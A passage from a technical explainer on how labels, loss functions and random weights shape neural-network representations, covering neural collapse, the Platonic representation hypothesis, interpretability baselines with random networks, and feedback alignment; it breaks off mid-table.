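The size of the angle follows from the other conditions. Suppose K vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine c with one another. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Class means measured from their centre add up to zero, so this must be zero too, which gives

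c = −1/(K − 1)

No arrangement has a lower average cosine, because a squared length can't be negative. With three classes, the cosine is −0.5 and the means form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with 1,000, the means are almost at right angles.

A fully collapsed classifier for cats, dogs and trucks therefore puts cats as far from dogs as from trucks. The distances between its training images show only which images share a label.

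### Why the standard theory leaves out the inputs

The usual explanation of neural collapse comes from the unconstrained features model. This model drops every layer before the last and treats each image's representation as a free variable that training can adjust directly, like a weight. Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the size of the representations and readout vectors.

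The photographs don't appear in this problem, so replacing every picture of a cat with random static wouldn't change the problem or its solutions. For given readout vectors, replacing the representations of two images that share a label with their average never raises their total loss, and it lowers the penalty, so the best solution puts them at the same point. The classes differ only in name, and the best arrangement spaces them evenly. According to a summary in *CÆNL* (2026), under the theory's assumptions, every solution with the lowest loss has this form, and gradient descent can move downhill from any other resting point.

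A real network has to compute its representations from the images with weights that all the images share. An update that moves one photograph's representation also moves those of similar photographs, whatever their labels. The model leaves out this effect, so it describes where training could end if the network were flexible enough, but not how training gets there.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that collapse was incomplete on the harder tasks in 2020. The variance within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variance between them for handwritten digits, but exceeded it for a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training on randomly altered copies of the images, which is now standard, makes complete collapse even less likely. *CÆNL* cites theoretical results in which models with several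 free layers tend toward solutions with fewer dimensions. In a theory of shallow ReLU networks that does include the data, collapse depends on the architecture and on how noisy the inputs are, and it can occur in networks that perform badly on new examples.

### Merging and splitting classes

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested what networks learn when labels group dissimilar images together. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the networks' representations collapsed into five evenly spaced clusters.

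The average distances between the ten original classes, however, showed that each class drew together early in training, although no label separated airplanes from dogs. The merged pairs drew together only later. At the end of training, even after 1,000 passes through the data, two airplanes were still closer on average than an airplane and a dog.

To measure how much information about the ten classes remained, Yang and colleagues laid out the representations on a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They divided each merged class into two clusters and used the clusters as labels for a linear probe of the original representation. Under the matching of clusters to classes that gave the highest accuracy, the probe classified more than 93% of new photographs correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The procedure required knowing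 that each merged class had two parts, but not which photographs belonged to which part.

Even with this result, the differences within each cluster may be very small. Suppose airplanes and dogs form two tight groups 0.01 apart, while the merged classes are 1 apart. A probe can separate airplanes from dogs perfectly, but the gap between them is so small that they look collapsed together in a similarity matrix.

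The opposite experiment split each of the ten classes at random into two, giving 20 labels. The two halves of the cat class differed only in their labels, so the network had to memorise which label each cat had. The representations first formed ten clusters and later moved towards 20, but the two halves of each original class stayed closer to each other than to the rest.

A network trained on merged classes preserves more detail when those classes look more different. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 official groups. Yang and colleagues found that a network trained on the group labels mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, trains and pickup trucks. When they grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group separated much more clearly.

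A version of the effect provably occurs in a small network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four separate clusters. The first two share one label, and the last two share another. Each weight update adds multiples of the inputs, so the hidden units come to respond more to the cluster centres than to the noise in individual examples. Two clusters with the same label but different centres then get different hidden representations. In practice, the effect depended on the architecture and training settings. ResNet and DenseNet classifiers kept the detail within merged CIFAR-10 classes, but VGG classifiers did not.

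### Early structure that fades

The puzzle is greater for language models. Word2vec can learn that two words are similar because they occur with many of the same neighbours. A long passage of text, however, rarely occurs twice, so a language model usually sees it followed by just one word. If each passage has a single correct label and training leads to collapse, the model should retain no information about which passages with different next words are alike.

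Zhao and colleagues tested this with small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and an artificial language of colours and shapes. Each of its 800 inputs has a unique ID, a colour word and a shape word, for example "768 dark-red small-circle". There are two colours and four shapes, each with three variants, and the label is one of the eight colour-shape combinations, such as "red circle". Under the loss, "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

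The researchers compared each model's similarity matrix with two predictions. In one, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (2, 1 or 0). In the other, it depends only on whether they have the same label. By epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the largest model's matrix resembled the first prediction. By epoch 10,000, that pattern had weakened and the matrix had become more like the second. The early pattern remained when the researchers left out all pairs with the same label, so it wasn't just a side effect of inputs with the same label clustering together.

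They explain the early phase with a simpler model, which adds together one learned vector each for the ID, the colour and the shape. Every label has 100 examples, so the vector for "red" receives updates from 400 examples, the vector for "circle" from 200, and the vector for an ID from only one. After one step, a red circle has moved roughly 201 parts towards the readout vector for "red circle", and 100 parts towards each of the four labels that share its colour or shape. The next table shows what this implies if the eight readout vectors already have their collapsed arrangement. The first column of figures gives the cosine between the first movement of a red circle and that of another input, and the second gives the cosine between their representations after collapse.

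| Compared with a red circle | Cosine of first movements | Cosine after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Red square (same colour) | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Blue circle (same shape) | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Blue square (nothing shared) | −0.71 | −0.14 |

The attributes dominate at first because many examples share them. The ID vectors can later correct each example separately, which makes the collapse possible. Zhao and colleagues prove that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the simpler model ends in the collapsed arrangement. The proof requires the model to scale every representation to length 1. Without that scaling, the shared attributes still organise the representations at the end of training.

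The largest models showed the clearest attribute structure early on, although small models have less room to store separate labels and might be expected to rely on shared attributes most. The largest models also came closest to collapse later. Eight equally spaced labels need seven dimensions, so the models with four or six axes could not have collapsed completely.

Attributes lasted longer in a more complicated language, where a word's position in a grammatical tree determined which earlier word controlled the label. The attribute structure peaked later and was still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, especially in models with only 8 or 16 axes.

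These results fit the image experiments better than they first appear to. Models trained on the merged CIFAR-10 classes kept small differences between images with the same label, whereas the colour-shape models lost similarities between different labels. The closest comparison is with the classes that Yang and colleagues split in two, where the similarity between the halves also weakened late in training but didn't disappear.

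Large language models may never reach the late phase. They usually train on most of their text once or a few times, whereas the colour-shape models trained on the same 800 examples thousands of times. The same opening words also recur in texts that continue differently, which gives a language model some of the shared targets that this experiment deliberately removed. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their findings apply to training on fresh text.

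### What networks learn from random labels

Random labels have no connection to the content of the images. A large enough network can still memorise them, and Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that the network learns something about the images in the process.

A network trained on random labels learns the principal components of the inputs in its first layer. These are the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary most, next most and so on. The proof relies on symmetry and assumes that the inputs follow a multidimensional bell curve centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction. Random labels favour no direction either, so only the inputs can give the trained weights preferred directions. On average over many training runs, the first-layer weights therefore vary along the same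 principal components as the inputs. The proof does not establish how much the weights vary along each component. In experiments, this amount first rose and then fell as the inputs' own variation along a component increased.

This pattern holds for the weights as a group. Individual units don't each align with one principal component, and Maennel and colleagues note that the alignment isn't obvious from looking at units one at a time.

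Researchers tested whether a network learns anything useful from random labels. They trained an image classifier on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, shrank its weights back to their original overall size, and retrained it on 25,000 other photographs. It learned the new labels faster than a network with fresh random weights, whether the new labels were real or random.

In a small network, they could obtain almost the whole benefit without keeping any of the trained first-layer weights. It was enough to draw new weights at random with the same variances and correlations. They also worked out suitable weights for up to three convolutional layers from the photographs alone, with no labels at all, and then trained the network on real labels:

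| Layers with weights based on the photographs | Training accuracy after 100 steps | Training accuracy after 1,000 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| First | 34% | 61% | 55% |
| First two | 38% | 67% | 56% |
| First three | 41% | 68% | 56% |

Training on random labels can also harm later learning. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same architecture learned the second task more slowly than a fresh network. Units in the later layers had become so specialised that many stopped responding when the task changed, so their weights stopped updating. Wider networks were less affected because they had more units to spare. Even in the successful case, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than for networks that started fresh.

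More recent experiments show that alignment with the photographs can't be the whole explanation. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a network with six convolutional layers and measured training time by when accuracy rose fastest. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch of training on one set of random labels saved about one epoch of training on another. This was roughly true even when the two sets of labels belonged to different photographs.

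They then replaced the first set of photographs with images made of random pixels. Random pixels vary equally in every direction, so the network can't learn the principal components of natural images from them. Yet for a while, each epoch on random pixels shortened later training on photographs by more than one epoch. When every epoch used new random images, the network never did better than chance, but later training was still faster, though by less. Drawing new labels for the same photographs every epoch, however, made later training slower than starting from scratch. Consistent labels therefore seem to matter more than repeated or realistic images.

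Yu and Guth also traced the benefit to particular layers. The last layer's weights had grown to almost 24 times their original size, and shrinking them back removed that layer's entire contribution. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and their contribution remained after the same correction. The variances and correlations of the weights had explained nearly the whole effect in the small network of Maennel and colleagues, but here they explained only part of the convolutional layers' contribution. The new study covers one architecture and one collection of photographs. It measures the speed of memorisation, so it doesn't show that random pixels teach a network anything about objects.

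### How far back the labels reach

Most work on neural collapse concerns the last layer, where the errors computed from the labels arrive directly through the readout. Zhao and colleagues repeated their measurements at every layer. In the colour-shape language, the label pattern was strongest near the readout, and earlier layers could keep their attribute structure after the last layer had become more label-driven. This division was less clear in their two more complicated languages, where the upper layers often showed both patterns.

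The first layer of an image classifier depends much less on the labels. Maennel and colleagues found that it aligned with the principal components of the photographs even when the network was trained on real labels. They attribute this to each first-layer unit receiving only a small patch of the photograph, perhaps three pixels by three, which contains almost no information about whether the photograph shows a cat or a truck.

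When only some of the labels are random, their effect depends on how badly they conflict with the images. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained classifiers on digits and on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the labels with random ones. To compare two representations, they took each image's nearest neighbour in one and checked how near it was to the image in the other. In large networks, moderately noisy labels produced almost the same hidden representations as correct labels, but the scores that the readout computed from them depended strongly on the noise.

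Training on completely random labels also changed the hidden representations. By the same measure, they contained less information than those of a network with random hidden weights. This is consistent with the faster learning that Maennel and colleagues observed, because weights can be quick to retrain without providing an informative representation before retraining.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar difference in the weights. The inner layers had low rank when the network was trained on true labels, meaning that they used only a few independent directions, and much higher rank when it was trained on random ones. This is probably because one direction can serve many photographs when the labels follow visible similarities, whereas arbitrary labels require the network to make many separate distinctions. The inner layers also became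 aligned with true labels and stayed aligned, but with random labels the alignment vanished later in training.

### Whether finer labels teach more

If labels determine what a network has to distinguish, more detailed labels should produce more detailed features. Hong, Cui and colleagues proved this for a small convolutional network and simplified images in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024). Each image belongs to one of two broad classes, such as cats or dogs, and to a breed within that class. Most images contain a feature shared by the whole class and a rarer one specific to the breed. A few difficult test images lack the shared feature.

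With only the broad labels, the network learns common features well, such as ear shape, which might be enough to tell nearly all the cats from the dogs. Once it has learned them, the output errors are small, so backpropagation hardly changes the weights to detect a rarer feature, such as the texture of a Persian cat's fur. With breed labels, that texture is as common among Persians as cat-like ears are, so the network learns both. In the proof, the error on difficult images approaches zero with breed labels but stays substantial with broad ones.

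Hong and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on a large version of ImageNet, varying how many categories they divided the photographs into. The more categories the model first learned, the more accurate it was after they retrained it on the standard 1,000 categories.

In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of detailed labels depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained small networks on either detailed or broad labels and tested both on the broad task. For networks trained on detailed labels, they added up the probabilities of the detailed classes within each broad class. In networks with ten hidden units trained on handwritten Japanese characters, detailed labels gave better results when there were few training examples, and broad labels did when there were many. Detailed labels generally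 helped more when the network had many parameters for each example. A small network with a lot of data had difficulty learning the detailed distinctions, and this made it less accurate on the broad task, even on the training examples.

Whether detailed labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. They never helped a network tell cats and dogs from cars and trucks, since it can use wheels and paws without separating cats from dogs. They consistently helped when the task was to tell cats and trucks from dogs and cars, which requires most of the same boundaries as the detailed task. Pirovano and colleagues could not find a general way to measure this overlap between boundaries in real data.

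Yang and colleagues had merged pairs of this kind, and their network separated the members of each pair without detailed labels. But it mixed up bicycles and motorcycles, which look alike and share an official group. Detailed labels should therefore add most to a representation where classes look similar. The added detail may or may not improve accuracy on a broad task, which is all that Pirovano and colleagues measured.

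### When the task relates the labels to each other

Neural collapse arranges all classes as if they were unrelated, but in some tasks they are related. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 becomes 13. Neural collapse would spread the 97 possible answers, each with its own label, over 96 dimensions, but the networks place both the input numbers and the readout vectors for the answers around circles in a two-dimensional plane.

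A circle separates the classes less well, since neighbouring answers are less than four degrees apart. Tan and colleagues calculate that this raises the loss by about 0.24 for readout vectors of length 1 and scores of moderate size. They represent weight decay by a penalty on the sum of the readout matrix's singular values. The circle has two singular values of about 6.96, for a sum of 13.9, and the collapsed arrangement has 96 of about 1.005, for a sum of 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty once the penalty's coefficient exceeds 0.24/82.6, or about 0.003. If the scores were ten times as large, the circle would raise the loss by about 2.5, and the threshold would rise to about 0.03.

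This calculation doesn't involve addition, so 97 kinds of animal would give the same figures. Addition matters because it gives the network a simple way to use a circle. If two points are the same distance from the centre, the sum of their vectors points halfway between them, so its direction depends on the sum of their angles. Photographs of animals have no comparable rule that would place each species in its own narrow slice of the circle.

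Adding the vectors isn't quite enough, though, because two pairs with the same answer can have sums that point in opposite directions. Suppose adding 1 to a number moves its vector 2/97 of the way around the circle. Then 24 and 73 lie at about 178 and 182 degrees, and their sum points to 180 degrees. The pair 0 and 0 has the same answer, 0, but its sum points to 0 degrees. This reversal affects about half of all pairs. Tan and colleagues exclude it by assumption, so their theory explains the circle better than it explains how the network computes the answer.

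They also explain why the readout becomes organised before the embeddings of the input numbers, as earlier studies had observed. Every update that backpropagation sends to a hidden representation is a weighted sum of readout vectors. Once those vectors lie in a plane, the updates do too, and weight decay gradually removes whatever lies outside the plane. Organisation therefore spreads backwards from the readout in this task, whereas in the colour-shape language it began with attributes that the inputs shared, and the labels became the main influence later.

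## Experiments that change the loss function or leave out training

Labels determine which answer is right, and the loss function determines the penalty for each kind of error. Several experiments keep the photographs and labels the same and change only the loss. Others replace human labels with a different objective, leave the weights random, or train without backpropagation.

### Nine loss functions on the same photographs

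In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with each of nine losses. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, is also used to train language models to predict the next word. Squared error gives the correct class's score a fixed positive target and every other score a target of zero. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target to the wrong classes, sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine softmax scales the representations and readout vectors to length 1.

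To test how useful the features were for other tasks, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise new categories, such as bird species or car models. They also tried fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on the new task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the nine losses.

| Loss | ImageNet | Birds, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
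|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

The softmax and squared-error networks did almost equally well on the task they were trained on, but a linear classifier identified car models correctly four times as often with the softmax features. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the distances between representations directly, identified 28.9% correctly with the softmax features and 9.1% with the squared-error features.

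Kornblith and colleagues attribute the disappearance of useful features to class separation. Every loss function that outperformed softmax on ImageNet also pushed the classes further apart relative to the variation within them. This separation helps the network predict the original labels, but it removes differences between images that share a label.

Suppose two photographs of sports cars get the scores (10, 4, 0) and (10, 0, 4) for "sports car", "minivan" and "pickup", because one car looks a little like a minivan and the other a little like a pickup. Softmax gives the correct label a probability of 99.7% in both cases, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.0025, so removing the difference between the photographs would barely lower the loss. With squared error and targets of (10, 0, 0), the 4 adds 16 to the sum of squares for each photograph, and the loss reaches zero only when both photographs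 have the same scores, (10, 0, 0).

The transfer task on breeds of cats and dogs fits this explanation well. The frozen features from label smoothing did slightly better on it than those from softmax, at 92.9% against 92.0%. ImageNet has separate labels for many dog breeds, so pulling each class together probably does little harm on this task.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences. Averaged over eight tasks, the best loss was only 0.2 percentage points better than softmax, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a CKA comparison of 18 networks, corresponding layers were very similar whatever the loss, until about the 13th of the network's 16 blocks. The loss had mainly changed the last third of the network, and fine-tuning can change those layers again, which may explain why the differences nearly disappeared. However, CKA can miss small differences, so the earlier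 layers may be less interchangeable than their scores suggest.

### Objectives that need no human labels

Contrastive learning replaces the labels with altered copies of each image. A program crops, blurs or recolours a photograph, and the loss is low when the copy's representation is close to the original's and far from those of other photographs. Someone still has to choose the alterations, and this choice, like labels, influences which features the network learns. If the alterations change the colours, for example, the loss penalises a representation that depends on colour.

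For some simple alterations, Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, calculated the best possible representation. The alterations shift the image, with whatever leaves one edge returning at the other, change its brightness and contrast, and blur away fine detail. The best representation measures how strongly the image contains stripes of various widths, known as spatial frequencies. Up to an overall scale, each coordinate is

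image's power at one frequency / average power at that frequency across the dataset

Suppose the average power is 100 at a coarse frequency and 4 at a fine one. An image with powers of 150 and 2 gets the coordinates 1.5 and 0.5. Shifting an image doesn't change its power at any frequency, so shifted copies stay close to the originals. Dividing by the average makes every coordinate vary by the same amount, which spreads different images as evenly as possible. Only the averages come from the data, and the alterations and the loss determine the rest of the formula.

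This solution is not unique. Any set of frequencies that survives the blur is equally good, and so is any rotation of the coordinates. Torralba and Weiss note that there is therefore no reason to expect such a representation to help recognise objects. Harder alterations, such as added noise, narrow the choice of frequencies. When the researchers trained small networks on photographs and on artificial noise images, the first layer learned striped filters, as the theory predicts. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't explain how deeper networks learn to separate cats from dogs.

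*Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas, 2026) compared objectives on questionnaires about 757 preschool children and their teachers. Principal component analysis gave a representation that grouped the children into four behavioural types. A contrastive objective that matched children to their teachers preserved these types less well, but it put the right child among a teacher's ten closest candidates 56% of the time, compared with 2% before. Adding a second objective, predicting behaviour, restored some of the grouping but made the matching worse.

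The improvement in matching is less impressive than it looks, because the earlier method could not learn which teacher answers go with which child answers, and ten random guesses among 757 children would include the right one 1.3% of the time. The disappearance of the behavioural types is more informative, because the children's answers were available for both representations.

Some comparisons of labelled and unlabelled training have found close agreement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Bansal and others (2021) that joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another and found that networks trained without labels were compatible with networks trained with labels. The join included a learned linear map, so the result shows that one network's representation holds what the other's later layers need, but not that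 the two representations have the same distances. The networks trained with softmax and squared error differed greatly in their distances.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, with different objectives or on different kinds of input. The choice of objective would then have less effect on what better networks learn. They name the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the events that produced both are the reality.

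Photographs and captions can't go through the same network, so the test compares a vision model with a language model, using Wikipedia images paired with their captions. For each pair, it finds the ten images closest to the pair's image in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of the ten images come from the same pairs as three of the ten captions, the overlap is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap across all pairs. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

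Language and vision models had more neighbours in common when the language model predicted text better, and also when the vision model was better. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more kinds of visual task were also more similar to each other. CLIP models, which learn from images together with their captions, were the most similar to language models. Fine-tuning CLIP models to predict ImageNet categories reduced this similarity, so the choice of objective still affected it.

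The main argument for convergence is that each new task rules out some representations. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, and a larger network is more likely to find one of them. But however many tasks there are, a readout can undo an invertible linear map applied to the representation. More tasks can therefore force a representation to contain more information, but they can't determine the distances between its points without another pressure, such as weight decay.

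*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even strong alignment between two models wouldn't show what either of them represents.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common similarity scores rise with network size, even when the networks have nothing in common.

The first comes from width. Suppose two networks give each of n inputs a random vector with d independent activations, each with a variance of 1. An input's inner product with itself is then about d, while its inner product with another input is typically about √d in size and can have either sign. Squaring and adding up the entries of one network's similarity matrix gives about n·d² for the diagonal and n²·d for everything else. The two networks agree only on the diagonal, where each input meets itself,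 so their expected CKA is about

n·d² / (n·d² + n²·d) = d / (d + n)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 axes, two unrelated representations would have a CKA of about 0.5. In the comparisons of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues examined, the ratio of axes to inputs (d/n) ranged from 0.19 to 8, for which the formula gives chance scores of 0.16 to 0.89. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but they still grow with width. The chance level for shared neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

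The second effect comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more opportunities for a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which image goes with which caption. They repeat the whole search over layers for each shuffle and find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. This threshold becomes the new zero. If it is 0.5 and the real score is 0.6, the calibrated score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

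They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. After calibration, the identities of close neighbours still matched, but the distances between them didn't. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

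### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Later work disputes this conclusion on several grounds. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole dataset, and it depends on numerical similarities, whereas the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are related.

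To separate the two, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Two models' trees can share links even if the lengths differ. After calibration, this overlap still generally rose with model size, so they conclude that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

They then added a requirement that the lengths match, by weighting each shared link by

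exp(−|log(length in one model / length in the other)| / τ)

where the lengths are relative to a typical large distance in each model. If a link is 10% longer in one model, it counts for 0.91 with a tolerance τ of 1, and for less than 0.0001 with a tolerance of 0.01. As the tolerance shrank, agreement fell and its rise with model size flattened out. The same happened for nearest neighbours.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the minimum spanning tree reflects less global structure than it appears to. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links rises with model size.

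Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration was the right correction for CKA. Because the correction takes the highest score over all layers, its threshold rises with the number of directions along which a model's activations vary. In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from properties of individual models, so it provides little evidence about whether two models agree. When they compared fixed layers, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original sign. Whether overall geometry converges is therefore still open.

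Another dispute concerns the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Koepke and others, in which the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapsed on larger datasets. If a collection contains 20 photographs of dogs, the ten nearest neighbours of one dog may all be dogs in both models. If it contains 20,000, the ten nearest may be dogs of one breed in one pose, so the overlap depends on much finer details. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset, which suggests that the collapse is at least partly due to a change in what the test measures.

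Two models can agree about which inputs are nearest neighbours but disagree about distances. For example, three inputs might be at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model, and at 1, 4 and 9 in the other. The inputs are in the same order of distance in both, so the nearest neighbours are the same. Shi and colleagues prove that two different contrastive objectives have this effect in a simplified setting. Both recover the same relation between inputs, but each passes it through a different increasing function. Several related predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so this may not be the main reason that models agree about neighbours but not distances in practice.

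### Interpretable features in networks with random weights

All these comparisons use trained networks, but some of the structure people find in a representation doesn't require training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

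They scored the results with a common automated method. A language model reads passages in which one of the autoencoder's directions is active and describes what activates it. It then tries to use that description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model tested, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

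In a control experiment, the researchers drew a new random vector every time a token appeared, instead of giving each token a fixed vector. The scores fell almost to chance, even though the trained model's later layers were still in place. A high score evidently depends on each token having a consistent vector, which a random network can provide.

The directions in the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. A direction that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. A direction that is active on a single word, such as "serendipity", is easy to describe and check,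 so it can score well without reflecting anything that the model has learned.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for one layer of Pythia-1B and added tests with known answers. The tests covered a person's profession, a review's sentiment, a news story's topic, and the language of a text or program. Probes on the full activations were right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one. A researcher who saw only the 84% might easily mistake it for evidence of learned concepts.

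The gap was wider for single directions of the sparse autoencoders. Directions from the trained model isolated the tested concepts much better, while directions from the random model did no better, or did worse, than reading individual axes directly. Yet the automated interpretability scores differed only slightly between the two models.

The result also depends on the kind of data. According to Heap and colleagues, earlier work on models of chess games found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In language, one word often indicates a concept, whereas a chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, depends on the positions of several pieces, so a network has to compute it.

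### How structure passes through random weights

A random network can preserve so much information because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02 in size. If every token has its own random vector, the average vector of a text still roughly records which words it contains. A probe for sports stories can use a weighted sum of the vectors for "goal", "match" and "striker" as its direction, and texts that contain these words will score higher than others even if the network has learned nothing about sport.

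Later layers change the distances but can preserve their order. For a wide layer of ReLU units with random weights, the new cosine between two inputs has a known formula. If the old cosine is c and the angle is θ, it is

(sin θ + (π − θ) · c) / π

One random layer changes cosines of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 between inputs to 0.32, 0.61 and 0.91. A second changes these to 0.49, 0.68 and 0.92. The inputs become harder to tell apart, but the most similar pair stays the most similar. Transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which helps preserve the original structure.

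Two untrained networks with different random weights will share many neighbours if they receive the same inputs, because both roughly preserve the order of similarities among those inputs. Shuffling the inputs of one network destroys this agreement, so the shared neighbours will pass the calibration test without any training. The agreement between vision and language models is harder to explain this way, since the pixels of a photograph and the words of its caption have no coordinates in common.

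Heap and colleagues suggest two ways random networks could also have superposition. Language may already consist of many features that are each rarely active, and a random network may pass this structure on. Alternatively, the random layers may strengthen the structure or create it from unstructured input. They built small models to show that both are plausible but did not determine which one explains their results.

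### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

High scores can also come from the sparse autoencoder itself. Its encoder computes which directions are active for an input, and its decoder holds the directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fully trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the decoder at random directions, another fixed the encoder, and a third limited how far the decoder's directions could move from their random starting points.

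| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Although the third version is called "random", training could still change its directions. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of axes, a random direction starts almost at right angles to any given feature, and a 37-degree turn can raise its cosine with that feature to about 0.6. The third version's good results may therefore reflect a fair amount of learning. The versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter test.

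Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered three features.

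Zhou and Klindt proved that sufficiently sparse causes are recoverable in principle, and these simulations show how often practical methods miss them. A method that misses them can still reconstruct the activations accurately, because many different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same activations.

### Learning without exact backpropagation

Backpropagation multiplies the output error by each hidden unit's outgoing weight to decide how that unit should change. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the outgoing weight in this step with a random number that never changes. The rule, called feedback alignment, is

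change in wⱼ = −η · (y − t) · bⱼ · x   (if the unit is on)

where bⱼ is the random number for unit j. The readout weights still learn in the usual way.

The two-unit network from the first section shows how this can work. The input is (1, 2), the target is 1, and the outgoing weights start at 1 and −1. Suppose both random feedback numbers are 1. The second unit's incoming weights then move in the opposite direction from the one backpropagation would give.

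| Steps of feedback alignment | Outgoing weights | Representation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 |
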